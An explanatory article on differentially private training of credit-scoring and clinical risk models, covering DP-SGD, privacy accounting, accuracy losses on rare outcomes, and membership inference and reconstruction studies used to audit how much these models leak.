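# Privacy and accuracy in differentially private credit-scoring and clinical prediction models

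## How a differentially private risk model is trained

A credit-scoring model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and a clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient will die or develop a disease. A program fits each model to past records with known outcomes. Lenders use past borrowers' income, debts, repayment history, and whether they paid the loan back, while hospitals use the health records of earlier patients. Staff then apply the model to new applicants or patients.

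A fitted model can leak the sensitive records it was trained on. Someone who can query the model or has a copy of it can sometimes tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, is a mathematical limit on this kind of leakage. Programmers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, which makes the predictions less accurate. Inaccurate predictions also hurt people, such as when a model misses a patient's decline or a lender turns down someone who would have repaid. Researchers disagree about which harm is worse.

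Researchers use fairly small datasets for this work. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) uses data on 29,986 credit-card customers to predict who defaults. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) predicted death in intensive care from 21,877 stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. The simplest model for either task is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, and training either model means finding good weights.

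### The guarantee

DP is a property of the training procedure, and the procedure has to involve chance: two runs on the same records must be able to give different models. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, give the version that nearly all private machine learning uses. A procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

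for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outcomes $S$. $D$ is the training data. $D'$ is the same data with one record added or removed. $S$ can be any collection of possible results, for example "all the models that would score Maria as high-risk". The inequality has to hold in both directions, so it does not matter which dataset contains the extra record.

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any training outcome. Suppose that 1% of training runs without Maria's record would produce a model that scores her as high-risk. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, at most 2.7% of runs with her record could do so, because $e^1$ is about 2.7. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1%. With ε = 10, the limit has no effect in this example, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. At ε = 0, the model would be perfectly private but useless, because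 its output would not depend on the data.

δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. The guarantee would allow a procedure that publishes each record outright with probability δ. With $n$ records, that procedure would expose δ × $n$ people on average, so δ should be well below 1/$n$. Suriyakumar and colleagues used δ = 0.00001 on 21,877 stays, which gives about 0.2 expected exposures in this worst case. The Gaussian noise in common training methods fails less severely, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the original one fails.

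This training protects individual "records", and the choice of what counts as a record is called the privacy unit. If one patient contributed twenty hospital stays and the guarantee covers single stays, the patient gets much less protection than the reported ε suggests. Ponomareva and colleagues work out a case with up to 20 examples per person, in which a guarantee of ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person and δ grows from $10^{-24}$ to about 0.000005.

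Two consequences of the definition matter most in practice. Privacy losses add up, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most ε = 1. Later computation also cannot undo the protection unless it uses the raw data again. A hospital that has trained a model privately can therefore query it any number of times, or publish the weights, without using any more of its privacy budget.

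### One training step

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. The program draws a random batch of records, calculates which change in the weights would reduce the prediction error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this thousands of times. Every record in the batch affects how the weights move, and an unusual record can have a very large effect.

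Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version, DP-SGD, the form that programmers still use. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on ways to verify that a training run really was private, has essentially the same formulas ten years later. For each record $x_i$ in a batch of about $L$ records, the program computes that record's own gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers that records how the error on $x_i$ changes with each weight. It then carries out three operations:

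$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \tilde g$$

The left-hand formula clips each gradient $g_i$. If its length $\|g_i\|$ exceeds a fixed limit $C$, the program scales it down to length $C$; otherwise the gradient is unchanged. In the middle formula, the program sums the clipped gradients, adds a separate random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ$C$ to each coordinate, and divides by the batch size. The right-hand formula updates the weights θ, with the learning rate η controlling the size of the step. Because clipping prevents any single record from shifting the sum by more than $C$, noise proportional to $C$ is enough to hide any one record's contribution.

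For example, a toy credit model has two weights, one for missed payments and one for debt (as a multiple of monthly income). Both weights start at zero, so the model gives everyone a 50% chance of default. The batch has four borrowers, and $C$ = 1.

| Borrower | Missed payments | Debt | Outcome | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | repaid | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
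| Ben | 0 | 2 | repaid | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | repaid | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dev | 6 | 8 | defaulted | (−3, −4) | 5 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Without privacy, the four gradients add up to (−2.5, −2). Training moves against the gradient, so with η = 0.1 the weights rise to 0.0625 and 0.05. Missed payments and debt now both raise the predicted risk, as they should.

Clipping shrinks Dev's gradient to a fifth of its size, and the sum becomes (−0.1, 1.2). If σ = 1 and the random draws are 0.8 and −0.5, the noisy sum is (0.7, 0.7) and the average is (0.175, 0.175). Both weights end up at −0.0175, so after this step missed payments slightly lower a borrower's predicted risk.

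In this example, more data reduces the effect of the noise but not the error from clipping. With 400 borrowers in the same proportions, the clipped sum is (−10, 120) and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, so the missed-payments weight moves the right way. The debt weight still moves the wrong way, because clipping shrinks the defaulters' gradients and the other borrowers' gradients outweigh them by the same ratio as before. Later steps may correct this, since gradients change as the weights do. A larger $C$ would also help, but the noise grows with $C$, so the programmer has to trade clipping error against noise.

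Clipping also slows training, because it needs a separate gradient for every record, while standard software computes one gradient for the whole batch. Ponomareva and colleagues describe computing these separate gradients as the slowest part of DP-SGD. Published formulas can be misleading too. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 medical studies, gives formulas that add the noise after averaging the gradients, without dividing it by the batch size. Code that followed them literally with a batch of 200 would add 200 times too much noise.

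### Adding up the budget

Each training step adds some privacy loss, and a run may have 10,000 steps. Adding up the worst-case loss of every step gives a very large ε, but two facts allow a smaller bound.

One is random sampling. If each batch contains 1% of the records, then any given borrower has no influence at all on about 99% of the steps, and an outsider does not know which ones. The other is that the worst case rarely happens many times in a row. Abadi and colleagues exploited this by following the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output with the record and without it. The loss is itself random, because the output is. Their "moments accountant" computes a bound α(λ) on the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda \times \text{loss}}$ for a range of values of λ. These bounds add up across steps, and at the end the program converts the total into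 a guarantee with

$$\delta = \min_\lambda\, e^{\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon}$$

With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34. The moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run because its proof gives a tighter bound on the privacy loss. Most medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed use a close relative, Rényi accounting. Under this method, the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps use about twice the budget.

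Some researchers would go further and give up the worst-case guarantee. *FSL-BDP* (2026), which predicts when borrowers will default as well as whether they will, uses Bayesian differential privacy, where the accounting depends on how the data are distributed. This allows less noise for the same nominal ε, but it ties the guarantee to typical data, and borrowers with unusual records have the most reason to want the worst-case guarantee.

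The privacy accounting is correct only if it includes every step that used the data, and real projects get this wrong. Programmers normally try many settings and keep the best one, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD is highly sensitive to the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate, batch size and even the network's activation function. Each trial run uses the private records again. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their reported ε values are too low because they do not account for these runs. Rescaling the columns, which the toy model above badly needed, also uses averages computed from the private records. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) adds that accounting mistakes, wrongly calibrated noise and software bugs can make a theoretically private pipeline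 fail to protect privacy.

### Other places to put the noise

DP-SGD adds noise at every training step. In output perturbation, the programmer instead trains the model normally and adds noise once, to the finished weights. Choosing the amount of noise requires a bound on how far one record could have moved those weights, and nobody has a useful bound for neural networks. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the error function before training, then minimises the altered function as usual.

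Both methods suit simple models such as logistic regression, whose error function is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Objective perturbation in its standard form also requires training to reach that point. Where the conditions hold, Ponomareva and colleagues report guarantees of ε = 1 or less with only slight losses in accuracy. But they note that well-tuned noisy gradient descent does better even on these models. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise found that objective perturbation lost more accuracy than DP-SGD on hospital data.

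DP-SGD cannot train decision trees because it needs gradients, which trees do not have. Private forests instead rely on noisy counts in each tree, and every extra tree uses up more of the privacy budget. This is a drawback for lenders whose best models are built from trees.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues avoid training on the sensitive table by using PrivTab, their tabular foundation model. It was pretrained on many simulated tables and can make predictions on a new table without further training. PrivTab reads the private records once, clips them and adds noise to produce a compact summary, and makes all its predictions from that summary. Fitting takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with minutes for DP-SGD, and no settings need tuning on the private data.

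### Why size matters

The simplest risk model is a single number, the share of borrowers who default. Suppose a lender wants to publish an estimate of this rate with ε-differential privacy. Adding or removing one borrower changes the count of defaulters by at most 1, so the standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise with scale 1/ε to the count. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Dividing the noisy count by the number of records $n$ (treated here as public) gives a rate whose noise has a standard deviation of √2/($n$ε).

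The estimate would be uncertain even without privacy, because the borrowers are a sample. That sampling error is √(0.05 × 0.95/$n$).

| Records | ε | Privacy noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0022 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0154 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0154 |

With 10,000 records, the privacy noise barely affects accuracy because it is only a fifteenth of the sampling error. With 200 records, it is about half the sampling error and raises the combined error by 10%. With 200 records and ε = 0.1, the noise dominates, and the typical error is 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% default rate the lender is trying to measure. If the sample contains exactly ten defaulters, about 18% of attempts will return a negative default rate.

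Privacy noise falls as 1/$n$, where $n$ is the number of records, while sampling error falls as 1/√$n$, so privacy noise becomes the smaller of the two once the dataset is large enough. For a 5% rate, the two errors are equal at about 42 records when ε = 1 and at about 4,200 when ε = 0.1. A small rural hospital and a national bank can therefore run the same code with the same ε and get very different results.

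Similarly, in Abadi and colleagues' theorem for DP-SGD, the necessary noise level σ is proportional to the fraction of the data in each batch. If the dataset doubles while the batch size and number of steps stay the same, σ can fall by roughly half. However, a full model needs more noise in total than a single rate, because DP-SGD adds noise for every weight. If the model has $d$ weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ$C$√$d$.

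### Why rare outcomes suffer

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained medical models on 112,120 chest X-ray images, about five times as many examples as in their intensive-care data, but the larger dataset showed no better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Accuracy fell most on tasks with few positive cases, such as those with few deaths or few cases of a disease.

A model that has mostly seen people who repay makes its biggest errors on people who default, so their gradients are the longest. Clipping keeps each gradient's direction but limits its length, so it shortens these gradients the most. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that gradients from the same class mostly point the same way, while gradients from different classes are close to perpendicular. Each class's clipped gradients therefore add up in proportion to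 how common the class is.

The training algorithm then adds noise, whose scale doesn't depend on what the batch contains. Take a batch of 200 borrowers with a 5% default rate. The clipped gradients of the ten defaulters can add up to a length of at most 10$C$, compared with up to 190$C$ for the other borrowers. With σ = 1 and 10,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 100$C$. Most of the step is then random, and only a small share of it comes from defaulters. For a logistic regression with 20 weights, the noise has a length of only about 4.5$C$, which is one reason small models often lose less accuracy under strict privacy.

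This follows partly from the guarantee itself. DP is supposed to stop the model from depending on any one person, but when the data include only a handful of deaths, the model has to depend on each of them to learn anything about death. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards agency, made the same point about statistics in general when the agency issued its final DP guidelines in March 2025, saying that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

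*Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) concludes that some of the usual remedies for rare outcomes are inappropriate under DP, including SMOTE, which invents extra rare cases by blending real ones, and bagging, which trains many models on resampled data. With SMOTE, each real patient feeds into several invented ones and so needs more noise to hide. Giving errors on rare cases more weight in the error function worked better. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) instead adjusts the clipping and the noise to the share of falls in each batch. That share is itself private information, so the privacy accounting for any such scheme has to cover it too.

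Rare outcomes also affect how to measure accuracy. At a 5% default rate, a model that predicts "no default" for everybody is right 95% of the time, so researchers use other measures. The AUC (or AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a random person who defaulted above a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged people who are real cases) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags), and it is more sensitive than AUC to poor performance on rare outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in every 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% go on to default.

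A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. This matters to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities, even if the AUC is good.

### What the noise protects, and what it leaves alone

DP-SGD assumes that the lender or hospital is trustworthy, because the institution holds the exact records and adds the noise as it trains. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes a different arrangement, in which each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so the institution never sees the true data. People often picture this arrangement when they hear that a model is "differentially private", but it reduces accuracy far more. In the earlier example of 10,000 borrowers and ε = 1, each borrower would report their own default status and lie with a probability of about 27%, which is what ε = 1 requires. The lender can correct for the lies and estimate the default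 rate, but the privacy noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0096, nearly 70 times the 0.00014 it has when a trusted lender adds noise to the total.

DP-SGD also does not add noise to the data of the person being scored. The model receives an applicant's exact number of missed payments or a patient's exact blood pressure. The privacy guarantee covers the people in the training data, so a new applicant's details and score are as sensitive as they would be without it. Ponomareva and colleagues make this point in a footnote about models that receive private data at prediction time. An institution could also add noise to the predictions, but this is a way to protect the training data without private training. It limits how many predictions anyone may request, and a busy lender would reach that limit quickly.

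The raw database needs its own protection. Near and Darais (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the draft NIST guidelines, that a breach of the sensitive raw data will "completely nullify" any DP guarantee for that dataset. If a hospital trains its mortality model with ε = 1 and then loses a laptop full of patient files, the training does not protect those patients. The guarantee is very strong against an attacker who has the model but has not breached the database. Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the training method, holds the finished weights, and even controls every training record except the one being protected.

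DP does not prevent every inference about a person. Ten specialists, including Bun and Desfontaines, illustrate this with smoking in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), a reply to critics of the US Census Bureau's use of DP. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, even if he was never in a study. DP does not prevent this inference because the conclusion does not depend on his record. Near and Darais add that the older ideal, under which a database should reveal nothing about anybody, is generally impossible to meet while still using statistics to learn about the world.

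Even if a lender trains a credit model with strict DP, it could learn from the model that seasonal workers default more often. It could then charge every seasonal worker more, including one who refused to let the lender use her record. She may well regard that as an intrusion, but DP isn't designed to prevent it.

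## The case for a formal privacy guarantee

Some researchers think that hospitals and lenders should routinely train their risk models with differential privacy (DP). The fullest argument for this in medicine comes from a group in Germany and Britain that includes Moritz Knolle, Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert. They argue that an ordinary model exposes a few people very badly and barely affects the rest. The usual tests miss those few, and a hospital cannot easily predict who they will be. A guarantee that covers everyone in the training data protects them without the hospital having to identify them first.

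### How a membership inference attack works

Most of the evidence comes from membership inference attacks. The attacker already has someone's record, or part of it, and tries to tell from a model's answers whether that record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues built an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tried it on models from commercial machine-learning services, including Google's and Amazon's. Using datasets that included hospital discharge records, they found that these models can be vulnerable.

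Membership inference attacks work because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on training records than on new ones. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's error on it is below a chosen threshold. This mostly picks out records that are easy to predict. A reasonable mortality model will predict with high confidence that a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle will survive, whether or not his record was in the training data.

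The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), corrects for this by estimating how confident a model should be about one particular record. The attacker gathers similar data and trains many reference models, half with the target's record and half without. Each reference model gives a probability $p$ for the target's true outcome. The attacker converts it to a logit, ln($p$/(1 − $p$)), because logits follow a bell curve more closely than probabilities do. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the logits from models trained with the record and another to the logits from models trained without it, queries the real model once, and checks which curve fits its answer better.

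Suppose the reference models trained with Maria's record have an average logit of 2 (a probability of about 88%), the others average 0 (50%), and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The hospital's model gives 80%, a logit of 1.39. That answer is about 22 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so the attacker concludes that Maria was in the training data.

The same two curves show how exposed Maria is. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, score each record with

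$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two curves and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. Maria's score is 0.998. If the two averages were only 0.05 apart, her score would be 0.53, and the attacker would do little better than guess.

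Training a hundred or more reference models takes a lot of computation, but a newer variant of the attack needs only one or two. Knolle and colleagues used it against two public chest X-ray models, with one public model trained on a third dataset as the reference. The attack reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 without a graphics processor. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may explain part of the attack's success, though a real attacker would often face the same mixture.

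*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership inference as the main tool for measuring what a model leaks, and as a bound on how well other attacks can do. The reasoning is that anyone who could rebuild Maria's record from a model would also know that her record was in the training data, so if nobody can tell whether it was there, nobody can rebuild it. This argument requires that even the best possible attack fails, and a failed experiment with a weak attack proves much less.

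### When membership is the secret

Learning that someone was in a training set is often harmless. If a hospital trains a model on everyone who visited its emergency department, membership reveals that a person once went there, which the attacker may already know. Knolle and colleagues accept this and say the harm depends on whom the training data covers and how the hospital deploys the model.

Their example of a harmful case is a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer. Many people besides oncologists might hold someone's routine blood results, such as an insurer or an occupational health service. If one of them used those results to attack the model successfully, they would learn that the person had cancer.

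Membership in a model's training data can be sensitive in lending too. For an ordinary credit-scoring model, it mostly reveals that somebody once borrowed from, or applied to, a particular lender. But lenders also train models on borrowers who defaulted, to estimate how much of a defaulted loan they will recover, and a debt-relief charity might train a model on its clients to predict who will complete a repayment plan. In both cases, membership reveals serious financial trouble, which could be years old. In the United States, most negative entries drop off a credit report after seven years, but a model trained on them may stay in use after that, and copies of it may last even longer.

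### Averages hide the most exposed patients

The main evidence for the group's position is the audit that Knolle and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026. It covered seven clinical datasets: chest X-rays from two hospitals, mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, retinal images, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and emergency-department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models were trained on any given patient's data and about 100 were not. They took steps to prevent overfitting because it makes leakage worse. Where a patient had several records, they used the highest score, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

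Across all records, the attack did barely better than chance, so a hospital that ran the standard test would have concluded that its model was safe. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some of them the attack was almost always right.

Both findings can be true because an average can hide a few extreme scores. If one patient in 100 has a score of 0.998 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.505. Auditors usually try to account for this by reporting how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 1 in 10,000. Knolle and colleagues found that this measure also understates the risk to the most exposed patients, and they want audits to report results for each patient.

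Tabular foundation models show a similar pattern. Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked two recent ones, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, after giving them records from a maternal-health dataset. For the most exposed women, even a cautious estimate of the attack's accuracy approached 100%.

These figures are for an attacker with plenty of similar data and computing power, and critics doubt that many real attackers have both. The attacker also needs to know a lot about the target. Knolle and colleagues used the emergency-department data to test a weaker attacker, who had only 20 of the 64 facts in each record, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack generally did worse, but some patients still had high scores. This attacker still knew the outcome the model predicts, in this case whether the hospital admitted the patient.

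Bigger models expose more people. On the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted the patients with a score of at least 0.95 for four models of increasing size. The smallest model had none, the next had 1 in 10,000, the third had 1 in 1,000, and the largest had 1 in 10. The largest was also much better at diagnosis. On a much larger set of chest X-rays, the trend was similar but the scores were generally lower. The skin dataset has only 16,523 images and no patient identifiers, so 1 in 10 is probably a poor guide to the rate in a large hospital system.

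There is a theoretical reason to expect this trend. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2020 that when data contain many rare types of case, a model may have to memorise individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Feldman's result supports their view that careless training is not the only cause of leakage, but the same dependence on single records makes private models lose accuracy on rare outcomes.

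Some groups are overrepresented among the most exposed patients. In the emergency-department data, the 1% of records with the highest scores included 31% more records from Black patients than expected for a group of its size, 18% more from patients with cancer, and 126% more from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the top 1% of mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models for that dataset predicted breast density and their training never used the tumour findings.

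Small groups tended to be over-represented, which fits Feldman's result, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so size is not the whole explanation. The percentages describe who is in the top 1%, not how likely an attack on any of these patients is to succeed. Medicaid patients could fill a hospital's top 1% even if their scores were all modest.

Knolle and colleagues worry about a vicious circle for under-represented groups, who often get worse predictions as well as less privacy. People in these groups then have little reason to contribute their data, and without it the predictions will not improve. Doctors also cannot recognize some of these groups from medical images, such as patients of different races in chest X-rays, so a hospital that tried to protect only vulnerable patients would have trouble identifying them.

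### What the guarantee adds

Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind, because later computation on a private model cannot undo its protection. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, an attacker who thinks there is an even chance that Maria was in the data cannot become more than 73% sure from the model. The limit is the same for a patient with a rare tumour as for one with a common cold. It also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing a model cannot do.

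In the audit, the attack grew weaker for the exposed patients as ε fell, and most results stayed under the theoretical limit. But at ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded it. The privacy guarantee applied to each record, and these patients had contributed several. The researchers conclude that full protection requires patient-level DP. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) likewise describes DP as a rigorous defence against membership inference, provided that the programmer applies it meaningfully.

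Other common safeguards do not prevent this attack. Removing names does not help, because the attacker already knows whose record they are testing. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, also fails because the attack works on the finished model. The attacker needs only one query per target, so only a very strict query limit would stop someone who has a short list of names and is willing to wait.

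Knolle and colleagues advise hospitals to protect vulnerable models with verifiable methods such as DP, "and/or strict access controls". They consider DP the most promising solution and are optimistic that it need not reduce accuracy much, citing studies in which models with strong guarantees lost little. Critics think the loss is larger and harms patients.

### When old records distort new diagnoses

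The argument so far depends on an attacker, but *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a September 2026 follow-up by Knolle, Menten and colleagues, describes a harm that does not. When a patient returns to a hospital that trained its model on their old records, the new record may resemble the old ones closely enough to pull the prediction towards the patient's earlier state of health.

In the paper's illustration, Alice contributed three normal ECGs to the training data. Years later she has a heart attack, and a new ECG shows it. A model trained with her old ECGs gives a heart attack a much lower probability than an otherwise identical model trained without them, so her doctor may miss the heart attack.

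The experiment had the same basic design as the audit. The researchers used four datasets, two of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency-department records, and split each patient's history into earlier and later records. They trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each later record, they tested whether the 100 models trained on that patient's history gave different predictions from the 100 that were not. As a check, they split the models at random and found no significant differences.

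Most later predictions changed little, but a few moved by more than 70 percentage points. The effect faded with time, though not completely. In one ECG archive that goes back to the 1980s, the researchers detected it in records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

On the emergency-department data they compared three types of model:

| Model | Training records with a significant change | Later records with a significant change | Largest change in a later record | AUC on new patients |
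|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 points | 0.834 |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 points | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 points | 0.825 |

The random forest's 93.53% is a share of the training records, and the test can detect very small changes. For patients who come back, the relevant figure is 2.25%, or 1,469 of 65,402 later records. The forest memorised so much partly because its trees could keep splitting until a group had only four records, so a single patient could make up a quarter of the evidence behind a prediction. Logistic regression, by contrast, spreads every patient's influence over one small set of weights.

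A hospital can also reduce the problem without DP by using logistic regression. In this comparison, it affected about a sixtieth as many later records as the random forest, and its AUC was less than 0.01 lower. That small loss weakens the case for adding noise when the data are simple tables of clinical facts. Logistic regression is poorly suited to ECGs and X-rays, so this option doesn't help there.

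The researchers then simulated how the changes would affect diagnosis. When patients returned with a condition absent from their training records, models trained on those records had significantly lower sensitivity, meaning they flagged a smaller share of real cases. When patients returned with unchanged health, the same models' performance appeared better than it really was. Because most patients return with conditions they already had, a clinical trial that mixed the two groups could miss the harm.

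The size of the harm is uncertain. Knolle and colleagues call the number of missed diagnoses modest. They measured the loss of sensitivity only on records where they had already detected memorisation, and they split the histories in a way that increased the number of new conditions. No doctor was involved, and a doctor might have caught some of the errors. The study is good evidence of the effect and its direction, but it does not show how often the effect would occur in a hospital.

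Hospitals usually cannot prevent this harm by keeping the model away from patients whose records helped to train it, because they remove names from training data to protect patients and then no longer know who was in it. Many programmes also use models on the same population that supplied the data. Germany's breast-screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. Limiting access to the model does not help, because the harm comes from ordinary use by authorised doctors.

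Differential privacy reduced memorisation on the two ECG datasets where Knolle and colleagues tested it. With a guarantee for each record, memorisation remained substantial even at ε = 1. With a guarantee for each patient, it almost vanished from later records. On one dataset they found two affected later records at ε = 1,000 and none at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and on the other they found none at any setting.

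The result for ε = 1,000 is odd, because a guarantee that loose offers no protection in practice. The benefit must have come from the clipping and noise, or from how the researchers set up the training. To protect whole patients, they kept only each person's most recent record, which cut one dataset from 475,512 records to 146,332. The experiment therefore supports private training that protects whole patients, but gives little evidence that the formal bound has to be strict. The private models were also less accurate, partly because of the discarded data.

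Knolle and colleagues studied only medical models. Lenders also have returning customers, and a model trained on a borrower's default might score that same borrower years later. The effect would be harder to see in lending, because lenders deliberately use past defaults to predict new ones.

### Tests on loan data

There is less evidence on lending, and it is more mixed. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN, which takes the lender's past records as input each time it makes a prediction. They used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and varied what the attacker could do.

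| What the attacker can do | Attack AUC | Members caught when 1% of non-members are wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| See only the predicted class | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| See the predicted probability | 0.66 | 4.7% |
| See the probability and plant 20 false copies of the target's record | 1.00 | 99.8% |

An attacker who sees only "good risk" or "bad risk" learns very little. An attacker who sees probabilities does better than guessing but still misses most people, although another run on the same dataset reached an AUC of about 0.76. The result in the last row is alarming, but the attack requires someone who can add records to the lender's own data, such as a dishonest employee. Larger datasets also leaked. On 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign, an attacker who saw probabilities reached an AUC of 0.63.

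Wahdany and colleagues then applied their own DP method, and the attack's success on German Credit dropped to near chance at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, partly because the private model had learned little. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on good and bad risks, fell from 67% to 57% or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same caution applies to a more reassuring result. Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on random forests for 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients, with 100 reference models for each target. The attack failed even without DP. Allana and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm, unusually, chose the questions in each tree at random instead of fitting them to the data. The forests were right about 78% of the time, but a model that predicted "no default"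 for everyone would do equally well, since about 22% of the clients defaulted. This suggests the forests had learned little about the borrowers that could leak.

Ordinary random forests can leak a great deal about their training data if the attacker has the whole model. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, rebuilt training data from the forest, using the same Taiwanese clients among other datasets. A popular software library stores the number of training records of each class that reached each branch of every tree. One tree might show that three defaulters had a low credit limit and a late payment, and another that two defaulters were under 30. Each count limits what the original table could have contained. The researchers used a general-purpose solver to look for a table that satisfied all these constraints.

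The solver perfectly recovered samples of 100 clients, with 22 yes-or-no facts about each, from deep forests in which every tree used all the records. With 100 trees, this took less than three minutes on average. Most forests instead train each tree on a random resample, which gave some protection. The solver still recovered most of the data when it found an answer, but on the largest forests for the credit data it found no answer in four out of five runs. The attack needs the stored counts, so it does not work through a scoring website, but it could work for a vendor, partner bank or auditor who receives the complete model.

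Lenders can also leak data when they explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells a declined applicant what would have changed the result, such as a lower balance on existing loans. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether someone who collected many such explanations could tell whose records the model was trained on. On about 10,000 home-equity credit records, the attack AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.53, close to chance.

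One of the methods in that test looked up a suitable real customer in the training data and returned that customer's details as the explanation. On average, each of its explanations had 0.81 exact matches in the training data, but the attack AUC was only 0.53. An auditor who looked only at the attack score would have passed a system that gave real customers' records to strangers.

All of these lending experiments used public research datasets, and none tested an attack on a credit score that a lender was using to decide real applications. They show that loan models can leak, but they give no evidence that anybody has exploited this against a borrower. Ferry and colleagues thought in 2024 that it might be only a matter of time before reconstruction led to breaches of large datasets.

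### Model leaks and database breaches

In the best-known exposure of credit records, intruders broke into the systems of Equifax, a US credit bureau, in 2017 and took personal data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Identity thieves can use these details to open credit in somebody else's name. Differentially private training would not have helped, because the intruders copied the files directly rather than extracting data from a model.

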